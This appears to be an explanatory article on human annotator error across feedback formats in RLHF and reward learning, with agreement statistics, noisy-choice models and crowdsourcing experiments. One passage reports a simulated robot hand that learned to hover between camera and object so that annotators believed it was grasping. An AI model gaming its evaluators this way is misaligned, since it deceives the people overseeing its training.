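# How often people err when they give demonstrations, ratings, rankings and written feedback

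## The four kinds of feedback and what counts as an error

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give an AI system about how they want it to behave. Developers rely on it when nobody can write down a formula for success, such as what makes a summary good or a reply helpful. People can give feedback in several forms and make mistakes in all of them. How often and in which direction they err depends partly on what each form requires them to do.

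The best-known way of using such feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as three linked steps. First, people judge a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, so that it can score new outputs. Finally, they adjust the first model until its outputs score highly with the reward model. The reward model learns to imitate mistaken judgments along with correct ones, and the final step then optimises for both. The judgments usually come from annotators, people whom a company or laboratory pays or asks to provide them.

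### The four formats

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that summarises reports. One report is a twelve-page inspection of a road bridge, and its main finding is that two bearings need replacing within a year. An annotator can help in four ways.

She can write the summary herself, which is a demonstration. The simplest way to use it is imitation, in which the developer trains the model to produce her text when it receives the report. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function, a rule for scoring behaviour, that would explain why she wrote that text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several difficulties with this method: demonstrations generally fit more than one reward function, it is hard for the learner to do better than its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they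 would prefer from a machine.

She can instead read a summary the assistant wrote and rate it, say 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The reward model then learns to predict that rating.

A person makes a pairwise comparison when she reads two summaries and picks the one she thinks is better. Training adjusts the reward model to give the summary she picked the higher score. Her choice doesn't show whether both summaries were excellent or both were poor. A ranking puts more than two outputs in order, and a ranking of four summaries contains six pairwise comparisons.

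Or she can write a critique, such as "It leaves out the one-year deadline, and the second paragraph repeats the first." Written feedback is the hardest format to turn into a training signal. Kaufmann and colleagues describe systems that extract only the sentiment of a comment, and others in which a language model rewrites the reward function's code in response to the comment. If someone also corrects the summary, the developer can train the reward model to prefer the corrected version to the original.

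The formats differ in how much freedom they give the annotator. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) classifies feedback partly by how many answers a person can choose from. A comparison has two possible answers and a seven-point scale has seven. For a demonstration the number is practically infinite, and the annotator has to imagine an output that does not exist yet.

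### Four standards of error

If the annotator prefers a summary that says the bridge passed its inspection, she is wrong, because the bridge failed. Her answer contradicts ground truth, a correct answer known independently of her. Ground truth is the strongest standard for identifying errors, but also one of the hardest to obtain. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that nobody would need annotators if the truth about every item were already available. Researchers therefore build tasks whose answers they know in advance, or they ask experts to label a sample and treat those "gold labels" as true. Experts err too, so an error rate measured against gold labels includes some of the experts' own mistakes. On a matter of taste, such as how dry a summary should be, there may be no ground truth.

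An answer can also contradict the same person's earlier answer. If she scores the summary 6 in March and 3 in April, at least one score fails to reflect a stable view. Test-retest agreement measures this consistency, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Few papers report it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) provides one of the few measurements. Six annotators rejudged a random subset of their images after five months. The correlation between their old and new scores was 0.788, on a scale where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relation. Between different annotators it was about 0.67. People agreed with themselves more than with each other, but far from perfectly, so some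 of the disagreement between two people would remain even if they held the same views.

Asking an annotator the same question twice doesn't catch consistent errors. An annotator who always prefers the longer summary will give the same answer both times. A changed answer also isn't necessarily an error, because people learn about a task as they work and may revise their idea of what a good summary is.

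The next standard is the same person's answer in another format. Suppose she rates summary A at 6 and summary B at 4, then picks B when she sees them side by side. Her answers conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which one to trust. It may not even be an error. Kaufmann and colleagues review psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the form of the question shapes the preference. This standard also assumes that both questions measure the same thing. A person can rate one summary higher for accuracy and choose the other as "better" without making a mistake.

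Last, her answer may differ from other people's. The usual measure of this is inter-rater agreement, which is easy to compute for labels and scores, and many teams treat it as their main sign of quality. It is the weakest of the four standards because people can agree on a wrong answer, for instance when they misread an instruction in the same way, and can disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, a bridge engineer may want the load figures in the summary while a town councillor wants the cost. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes "variation" instead of "disagreement", since "disagreement" implies that the differing views cannot all hold.

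Harvey and colleagues distinguish five problems that can look like bad annotation. They count only one as error, when the annotator does not follow the instructions. In the other four, the instructions are ambiguous, the item contains too little information for any answer, the answer depends on personal values, or the wrong sort of person is answering. They add that agreement between annotators is not necessarily meaningful for preferences or for text that annotators produce themselves. This covers most pairwise choices between chatbot replies, and every demonstration. For example, two annotators can write different summaries of the bridge report without contradicting each other.

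### Noise and bias

Errors also differ in whether more data will remove them. Noise varies at random, so it averages out, but bias does not because it is consistently in one direction.

Suppose the summary deserves a 4, and two groups of five annotators rate it. The first group gives 3, 5, 2, 6 and 4. The second group overrates fluent prose and gives 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5. Annotators in both groups miss the right score by 1.2 points on average, but the first group's mean is 4.0 and the second's is 5.2. Adding a hundred similar annotators to each group would keep the first mean close to 4, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, but would leave the second near 5.2 because the new annotators would also overrate fluent prose. The second group's scores are also much closer together, so a developer who judged quality by agreement would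 choose the wrong group.

An annotator who adds one point to every rating does little harm, because the summaries still end up in the right order. The damaging biases depend on a feature that only some outputs have, such as length, confidence or visual appeal. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which annotators watched two-dimensional video of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Every annotator saw the same misleading view, so extra annotators would not have helped.

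The feedback format can determine whether a lapse averages out. In another example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value option A correctly at 1. Option B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. The average ratings are 1 for A and 4 for B, which underrates B but ranks the two correctly. In pairwise comparisons, A wins 60% of the time, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong result look more certain.

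The usual formal description of RLHF represents feedback as $y = f(H, x, \epsilon)$, where $H$ is the human, $x$ the output being judged and $\epsilon$ random noise. Casper and colleagues observe that current techniques also include differences between evaluators in $\epsilon$. Training then treats a considered minority view the same way as a misclick.

Of the four standards, only ground truth can reveal a bias that everyone shares. Asking a person the same question again reveals her random errors but misses any consistent bias. Asking in a second format can reveal a bias specific to one format, and asking other people can reveal a bias specific to one person.

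### What chance alone would achieve

Raw percentages from different feedback formats can't be compared directly, because guessing succeeds at a different rate in each. A coin toss picks the better of two summaries half the time. A random ranking of four summaries is right once in 24 tries, and a random score on a seven-point scale is right once in seven. Random typing almost never yields a good summary, because hardly any of the about $10^{71}$ ways to fill fifty characters with letters and spaces are English.

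An annotator who is right on 80% of pairs may be doing worse than one who gives the exact score 70% of the time. Random guessing would give the right answer for 50% of pairs but only about 14% of scores, so the first annotator has covered 60% of the distance from chance to perfection and the second has covered 65%.

The error rate for demonstrations also depends on the unit counted. If a writer makes errors in 5% of sentences, independently, then about 40% of their ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one error. A critique has no natural total to divide by, so researchers have to count the faults it misses and the faults it invents separately.

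### Kappa and alpha

Agreement between people needs a correction for chance as well. The most common one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines as

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is thus the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators actually achieved. Suppose two annotators sort 100 summaries into acceptable and not acceptable:

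| | Second annotator: acceptable | Second annotator: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: acceptable | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| First annotator: not acceptable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 85 of the 100 summaries, so $P_o = 0.85$. But one accepts 90% of the summaries and the other accepts 85%. If they assigned labels at random at these rates, both would accept a summary with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, and both would reject it with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. The agreement expected by chance is therefore $P_e = 0.78$, and kappa is 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. If each had accepted half of the summaries, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

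Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure based on disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. It can also give small disagreements less weight, which suits ratings because a 6 against a 7 matters less than a 1 against a 7. If the squared difference between two scores for the same summary averages 1, and the squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all the scores averages 4, alpha is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that people disagree systematically. There is no accepted threshold for a good value.

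Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. If the judgments were two-way choices with the options in shuffled order, chance agreement would be about 50%, and these rates would correspond to kappas of roughly 0.26 to 0.54. Agreement rates are not error rates, and estimating one from the other requires strong assumptions. If every pair of options had one right answer, and each person erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 25% of the time, and 77% agreement about 13%. Where some pairs have no right answer, part of the estimated error is only difference of opinion.

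*VariErr NLI* (2024) reports an attempt to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained their labels, then reviewed their own explanations and one another's. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after annotators had rejected some of their own answers, and 0.69 after their peers had rejected more. Part of the second rise comes from the procedure, since removing answers that peers reject leaves the answers that peers share. The first rise is better evidence of real mistakes, because annotators were rejecting their own answers.

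### Whether asking for less means fewer mistakes

Choosing between two finished summaries usually takes less work than writing one, and there are reasons to expect fewer errors too. Metz and colleagues predict that people will be least consistent when giving demonstrations, where they choose from a vast space of possibilities, and most consistent when comparing or ranking outputs they can see. Kaufmann and colleagues say that comparisons are less biased and more consistent than ratings. To give a score from 1 to 7, a person also has to decide for themselves what a 5 means, and scoring may be an unnatural task that people seldom do in ordinary life.

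A comparison contains much less information than a demonstration. *MAVRL* (2026) learns one reward function from several kinds of feedback together, and in its grid-world experiments the learner received 64 comparisons and 64 ratings but only one demonstration. These numbers were a design choice, not a measurement of how many comparisons are equivalent to one demonstration, but they give an idea of how much more a demonstration can contain. A proper measurement would have to account for the bits of information in each answer and how reliably people pick the better option, which theorists express as a rationality coefficient.

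The studies therefore need to establish whether people make fewer mistakes when a format requires less of them, judged by a stated standard and after allowing for chance. They also need to establish whether any such gain is worth the information that the simpler answer leaves out.

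## Theory: how much an answer tells when the person may be wrong

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as an imperfect choice from a set of options, so that even a written summary and a click on one of two buttons can be compared.

### Feedback as a noisy choice

The description has two ingredients. One is the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains every answer the person could have given. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each answer to the behaviour it stands for. The second is necessary because a reward function $r$ scores behaviour, not button presses or sentences. The probability that a person gives the answer $c$ is then

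$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c')))}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$, every answer is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the best answer approaches 1. At values in between, people make small mistakes more often than large ones. The value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a $\beta$ of 5 in one study may not mean the same as a $\beta$ of 5 in another.

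For a pairwise comparison the choice set contains just the two outputs on the screen, and each stands for itself. The formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_A)}{\exp(\beta r_A) + \exp(\beta r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta (r_A - r_B))}.$$

If summary A is worth one point more than summary B, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks A 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time. If the gap is only a tenth of a point, the second person picks A 57% of the time. In this model, a person's error rate depends on how close in value the two summaries are.

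For a demonstration the choice set is $\Xi$, every output the person could have produced:

$$P(\xi_D) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\xi_D))}{\sum_{\xi \in \Xi} \exp(\beta \, r(\xi))}.$$

The longer sum in the denominator makes a large difference to the error rate. Suppose there are a thousand possible summaries of the bridge report, and the best is worth one point more than each of the other 999. An annotator with $\beta = 5$ who compares the best summary with any other picks it 99.3% of the time. If she has to write a summary herself, she produces the best one only 13% of the time. Her $\beta$ is the same in both tasks, but when she writes, there are 999 worse options instead of one.

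Instructions in words fit the scheme too. The choice set is all the instructions she might have given, and "mention the deadline" stands for every summary that mentions it. Because the model treats the instruction as a choice, an algorithm can also learn from what she did not write. For example, she did not ask for the deadline alone, so she probably wants the summary to include other things too.

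Ratings are harder to fit into this framework. Jeon and colleagues include only a reward-or-punish signal. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds numerical ratings, with a choice set that pairs one output with each number in a range. But since every option in that set contains the same output, the Boltzmann formula alone would make all the scores equally likely. Modeling ratings therefore also requires a rule for how quality turns into a number.

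Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of the probabilities from the idea that people settle for an answer that is good enough. Suppose all we know about someone is that their answers fall short of the best one by an amount $\epsilon$ on average. Many patterns of choice have that average, and the Boltzmann model is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions about the mistakes. A larger $\epsilon$ corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. The model makes two outputs with equal reward equally likely to be chosen, so it can't represent a person who tends to favour the longer one.

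### The information in one comparison

Suppose that either of two summaries is equally likely to be the better one, and that the annotator picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Before she answers, the developer's uncertainty is exactly one bit. Afterwards there is still a chance $e$ that she was wrong, and the uncertainty that remains is

$$H(e) = -e \log_2 e - (1-e) \log_2 (1-e).$$

Her answer therefore supplies $1 - H(e)$ bits.

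| Error rate | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 6% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 17% | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 29% | 0.13 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The error rates from 6% to 40% are realistic. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) found rates across this range when paid workers compared items with known answers. As the error rate rises, information falls much faster than accuracy. An annotator who is wrong 17% of the time still does far better than guessing, but each answer carries only a third of the possible information. When the error rate $e$ is close to 50%, an answer carries about $2.9 \times (0.5 - e)^2$ bits, so halving a person's advantage over a coin toss cuts the information to a quarter.

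An annotator who was always wrong would supply a full bit of information per answer, as long as the developer knew this and reversed her answers. Mistakes destroy information when nobody can predict them, but predictable ones do damage only if the developer fails to allow for them.

The figures in the table are also upper limits in one respect, because they are calculated for a developer who has no idea which summary is better. If the developer is already 90% sure, an answer with a 17% error rate adds about 0.13 bits instead of 0.34.

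An answer can supply more information when the format allows more possible answers. An error-free score on a seven-point scale can supply up to 2.8 bits, and an error-free ranking of four summaries up to 4.6. An annotator who is right on 80% of pairs supplies 0.28 bits per comparison. An annotator who gives the exact score 70% of the time supplies 1.15 bits per rating, if all seven scores were equally likely beforehand and her wrong scores fall evenly on the other six. The format with more wrong answers can therefore still be the more informative one. That doesn't settle which format is better, because a rating tells where one summary stands on a scale, while a comparison tells which of two summaries is better.

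### When demonstrations tell less than comparisons

A person who demonstrates one output has chosen it over all the others, so a demonstration from someone who never errs is highly informative, at least at first. Jeon and colleagues simulated such people in small grid worlds, where an algorithm had to work out how much they valued different colours. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions fastest in the first few questions and then added little. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed them further.

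Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found the same pattern with a budget of five questions. They also proved that with unlimited questions, comparisons leave strictly less doubt about the reward than demonstrations do, because comparisons can rank any two paths. A perfect demonstration shows only that one path beats every other path from the same starting point, so even unlimited demonstrations don't show which of two inferior paths is worse.

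Both results assume that $\beta$ is infinite. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. In its simulations, people move through a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, and the algorithm has to work out which of a thousand candidate reward functions describes how much they value each colour. The researchers gave people the same $\beta$ in every format and calculated how much the single most informative question in each format would be expected to reveal. Demonstrations revealed the most when $\beta$ was high, and comparisons did when it was low.

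A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an annotator cares about exactly one of four things in a summary of the bridge report: the cost, the deadline, the load figures or the inspection method. The developer doesn't know which, so there are two bits to learn. She could write any of a hundred summaries. Four of them each concentrate on one of the four topics, and the other 96 are bland. The summary that concentrates on her topic is worth 1 to her and all the others are worth 0. The developer can ask her to write a summary, or show her the one about cost beside the one about the deadline. The expected information, in bits, is:

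| $\beta$ | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.47 |

At $\beta = 1$ she writes a bland summary 94% of the time, which reveals nothing about her interests. The comparison is more informative because the developer has left the bland summaries out of it. At $\beta = 5$ she writes the summary on her own topic 60% of the time, and the developer can then be almost certain which topic she cares about. The comparison can never supply more than half a bit, because half the time she cares about neither topic on offer.

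Ghosal and colleagues explain their own result similarly and work through a toy case with the same two effects. A noisy demonstrator may choose any of many uninformative options, which a well-chosen pair excludes. But the comparison may be about something that doesn't matter to the person. In the toy case, demonstrations became better than comparisons at a $\beta$ of about 1. If there was only one thing the person could care about, comparisons were better at every $\beta$.

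The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on choosing good pairs. In one of Larian and colleagues' simulated worlds, staying out of lava mattered most. Pairs of paths picked at random rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so the algorithm learned little from many of the comparisons, even though nobody made mistakes. A developer who shows annotators two almost identical drafts from the same model may learn little from their answers for the same reason.

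Assuming equal $\beta$ also favors demonstrations. If comparing is easier than demonstrating, people's $\beta$ should be higher when they compare, which gives comparisons a second advantage. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with a $\beta$ of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. An algorithm that assumed a $\beta$ of 1 for every type of feedback misjudged which questions were worth asking, so it learned a worse reward function.

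### Why overestimating people does more harm

An algorithm that learns from noisy choices has to assume a value for $\beta$, written $\hat\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work usually set $\hat\beta$ to 1 or another fixed number, regardless of the type of feedback. They argue that overestimating $\beta$ is much worse than underestimating it, and support this with three propositions.

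According to the first, if people never make mistakes, the true reward function is among those that fit their answers best, whatever $\hat\beta$ the algorithm assumes. This is too strong as stated, because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose A is worth one point more than B, and the person picks A. For any finite $\hat\beta$ above zero, a reward function that puts the gap at two points fits that choice better than the true one does. Both functions still rank A first, though, and often only the order matters for behaviour.

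According to the second proposition, the algorithm grows more confident as $\hat\beta$ rises. At $\hat\beta = 0$ it learns nothing from an answer, and at very high values it rules out every reward function under which the person's choice was not the best available.

If a person's choice was worse than the best option by an amount $\Delta$, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most $\exp(-\hat\beta\Delta)$. When $\Delta = 1$, this limit is 0.37 at $\hat\beta = 1$ and less than 0.01 at $\hat\beta = 5$. An algorithm that assumes people are nearly perfect (a high $\hat\beta$) will therefore treat a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function.

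Suppose an annotator values a summary one point more if it states the deadline, and cares about nothing else. She judges five pairs in which only one summary states the deadline. She picks that summary in the first four pairs, but in the fifth she mistakenly picks the other one, which happens to contain a photograph. Her answers could also mean that she values a photograph at one point, doesn't care about deadlines, and chose at random in the first four pairs, happening to pick the summary with the deadline each time.

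With $\hat\beta = 1$, the true explanation fits her five answers 1.7 times as well as the rival. If the algorithm underestimates her reliability, with $\hat\beta = 0.2$, the true explanation still fits better, but only by a factor of 1.2. If it overestimates her reliability, with $\hat\beta = 5$, the rival fits more than nine times as well, and the algorithm reaches the wrong conclusion. This happens because a nearly perfect person would almost never give the one wrong answer, so that answer affects the comparison much more than the four correct ones.

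Ghosal and colleagues found this pattern in simulations. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses by acting on the reward function it learned instead of the true one. When people were much noisier than the assumed $\beta$ of 1 implied, regret was far higher than with the correct value. When people were more reliable than assumed, regret was about the same as with the correct value. However, underestimating $\beta$ did make the estimated rewards less accurate. A low value is therefore the safer assumption for finding the best output, but not for estimating how much better it is.

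The researchers also tested a way to estimate $\beta$. They gave each simulated person a known goal, watched how well the person pursued it, and chose the $\hat\beta$ that best fitted the answers. Four goals with five answers each were enough to get an estimate close to the true value. For this method to work with real people, they must pursue an assigned goal neither more nor less carefully than they would their own.

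### Scores against comparisons

Ratings and comparisons need a different treatment, because a score is not a choice between behaviours. Shah and colleagues use two older statistical models. In both, each of $d$ items has a true quality $w$. In the cardinal model, a person's score is that quality plus random noise:

$$y = w_j + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_c^2).$$

In the Thurstone model, the person perceives the difference between two items with some noise and reports only its sign:

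$$y = \mathrm{sign}(w_j - w_k + \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_o^2).$$

Replacing the normal distribution in the Thurstone model with a logistic one of scale $\sigma$ gives exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta = 1/\sigma$.

Comparisons can't simply be scores with something removed. In most of the tasks that Shah and colleagues tried, people who compared items directly made fewer errors than people whose scores the researchers converted into comparisons. If people compared two items by scoring each in their head and subtracting, the comparison could never contain more information than the two scores, because processing data never adds information to it (a standard theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality). It would show which score was higher but not what the scores were. The noise in the comparison would also be $\sqrt{2}$ times the noise in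 a score, because it would include the errors in both scores.

Which format is better then depends on whether lower noise makes up for the smaller amount of detail. Shah and colleagues answer with a minimax theorem, which gives the error of the best possible estimation method in the case that is hardest for it. Suppose a developer collects $n$ answers and spreads them evenly, over all the items for scores and over all the pairs for comparisons. For large enough $n$, the expected squared error per item from scores is

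$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

This is the familiar rule for averages. With ten summaries and 200 scores, each summary gets 20 scores, and if $\sigma_c = 1$ the squared error is 1/20. For comparisons the theorem gives a range:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error per item} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}.$$

The number $\kappa$ equals $\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is a limit on how far any item's quality lies from the average. $\kappa$ is never more than 1/4.

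Both errors scale as $d/n$, so the number of answers needed grows with the number of items at the same rate in both formats, even though a comparison supplies at most one bit. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the choice between scoring and comparing depends on the two noise levels and on $B$, not on the number of items or answers, so if comparisons are better for a small project, they are also better for a large one of the same kind.

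The theorem doesn't give a usable threshold, however, because its two limits are so far apart. Even when $\kappa$ is at its maximum of 1/4, the upper limit is 400,000 times the lower one. If $B$ equals $\sigma_o$, the ratio is about 570 million. The theorem can then guarantee that comparisons do better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and that scores do better only if they are less than 1/200 as noisy. Almost any real annotator falls between these limits. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that finding the exact boundary would take tighter constants. Lee and Courtade, in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, later improved the lower limit, but the point at which comparisons are certain to do better depends on the upper one.

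The 2015 paper extends the result to questions in which a person picks the best of several items. If each question offers only a few items, the error shrinks at the same rate and only the constants change. The choice of pairs can matter more. If the developer arranges the $d$ items in a chain and asks people to compare only neighbours, the error grows faster with $d$ than if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, by at least an extra factor of $d$.

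The theorem also takes $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_o$ as given, so it doesn't show how noisy people are when they score a summary or compare two. Shah and colleagues advise developers to estimate this noise by collecting a few answers of each kind on items whose true values they know.

### Mistakes that lean one way

In all of these models the errors are random. If the longer of two summaries is better in 70% of pairs, an annotator who always picks the longer one has an error rate of 30%. An algorithm could fit a $\beta$ to that rate and treat her as a somewhat noisy judge, but more of her answers would only train it to score longer summaries higher.

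Fitting a single $\beta$ can still partly correct for some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, who gave too little weight to later rewards, and fitted a $\beta$ to their demonstrations as though their errors were only random noise. Regret was lower with the fitted $\beta$ than with $\beta$ set to 1. Fitting $\beta$ also helped with simulated people who paid attention mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. When the researchers combined moderate versions of the two biases, regret was 0.37 with $\beta$ set to 1, 0.11 with the fitted $\beta$, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than acting at random.

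Fitting $\beta$ didn't help with optimism, the belief that good outcomes are more likely than they are. An optimist may take a dangerous route because they don't expect anything to go wrong, and the algorithm infers that they don't mind the danger. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting $\beta$ for an optimist varied a lot between goals, so a value estimated on a practice goal was of little use for the real one. For some strong forms of optimism, the behaviour didn't resemble that of a noisy but unbiased person with any reward function. The effect of wrong beliefs about what will happen next also depends on the feedback format, because they distort a demonstration, which requires planning, but needn't affect a comparison of two completed routes.

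The fitted value didn't always work for short-sightedness either. When people gave almost no weight to the future, a noisy-choice model could imitate their behaviour well, but it could do this about equally well with many different reward functions, so the algorithm couldn't identify theirs.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from biases with the harm from ignoring them. When the algorithm was given a simulated person's type of bias, the bias sometimes hindered learning and sometimes helped it. When the algorithm instead assumed random errors with $\beta = 10$, the loss was much larger than any difference between the biases. In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead goes to a small reward because a bigger one is too far away for them to consider. The algorithm infers that the bigger reward can't be worth much more to them. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest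 that a lower, fitted $\beta$ would reduce such errors but not eliminate them.

A developer can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they were effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. An algorithm that assumes the shopper weighed both will infer that they like flashy packaging. In the worst case, it treats the best answer the person could give as the worst possible one, and updates towards the opposite of what they want. Demonstrations are more prone to this problem than comparisons, where the developer knows both options because they were on the screen. When an annotator writes a summary without the load figures, the developer has to guess whether she thought them unimportant or didn't understand them.

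Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct tiny unmodelled biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. They also give conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Only measurements of real annotators' answers can show how closely people meet those conditions.

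## Experiments with known answers: scoring against comparing

Researchers can count mistakes directly only when they know the right answers. Shah and colleagues knew them for five of seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They tested whether people err more when they give numbers or when they compare two items. They published the results in 2014 and, with different figures, in 2015.

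### The seven experiments

Each experiment had one task and 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to either a scoring or a comparing format. In the scoring format, workers gave a number for each item. They estimated how much of a box a circle filled, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the frequency of a piano note. They also rated taglines for a product from 0 to 10, and image results for the search term "Internet" from 0 to 100. In the comparing format, workers saw the items two at a time and picked, for example, the bigger circle, the older person or the more relevant image.

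The researchers then turned the scores into choices. If a worker guessed that one person was 34 and the next was 41, this counted as choosing the second person as the older. Two equal scores counted as half an error, which is what a coin toss would cost on average. Taglines and search results have no true answer, so for those two tasks the "error" is the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. These are the figures from 2015:

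| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines (disagreement) | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results (disagreement) | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

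Comparing was more accurate than scoring on all five tasks with true answers, with an average error of 19% against 25%. Disagreement between workers overstates how often they erred. If workers erred independently, 31% disagreement on search results would mean that each was wrong about 19% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% disagreement, so workers agreed on taglines only slightly more often than if they had been guessing.

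The times are for the whole task, and the two groups didn't do the same amount of work. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) lists the number of answers for six of the tasks. The counts imply that workers who compared items saw each item once, and so answered half as many questions as workers who scored them. With ten photographs, a worker gave either ten scores or five comparisons. Per answer, comparing was slightly faster on ages (about 6 seconds against 7), equally fast on piano notes, and slower on the other four tasks. For example, choosing between two paragraphs took about 79 seconds, while counting the mistakes in one took 66.

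### What changed between 2014 and 2015

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| City distances, scoring error | 46% | 20% |
| Spelling, scoring error | 46% | 42% |
| Piano notes, scoring error | 31% | 29% |
| Circle areas, scoring error | 18% | 17% |
| Taglines, comparing and scoring | 29% and 31% | 44% and 42% |
| Search results, comparing and scoring | 22% and 27% | 31% and 35% |
| Spelling, time for comparing | 144 s | 316 s |
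| City distances, time for scoring | 305 s | 144 s |

The 2014 result for city distances was the most striking in the study: people who scored did hardly better than a coin toss. In the later table, the gap between scoring and comparing is only three points. For taglines, the later table reverses which format did better. Two times also appear to have been mixed up in the first table, since the 144 seconds listed there for comparing paragraphs is listed for scoring distances in the later one. The journal version (Shah et al., 2016) repeats the later figures, so these are the ones to cite.

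One result may still rest on the old data. Shah and colleagues also repeatedly drew five workers at random from each group, combined their answers with a statistical model, and checked the resulting order against the true one. For city distances, the order based on scores had 46% of pairs the wrong way round, and the order based on comparisons had 23%. (These percentages follow from Kendall's tau, the measure of rank agreement they report.) The figure is the same in both versions, and it is hard to see how five people who each get about 80% of pairs right could together produce an almost random order.

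The other two tasks in this test don't have that problem. 24% of piano notes were in the wrong order when people compared them, and 35% when people scored them. For spelling, the figures were 36% and 44%. Comparisons did better even though five people comparing gave half as many answers as five people scoring. Scores came slightly closer to the true number of spelling mistakes, but the difference was much smaller than the margin of error.

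### Why the result was unexpected

Shah and colleagues conclude from the lower error rates that people don't decide which of two circles is bigger by scoring each in their head. If they did, both groups should have made the same number of mistakes.

They also use the table to justify assuming that a single comparison is less noisy than a single score. That doesn't follow, because a choice converted from two scores includes the noise of both. It can therefore be less accurate than a direct choice even when each score is more precise than a comparison.

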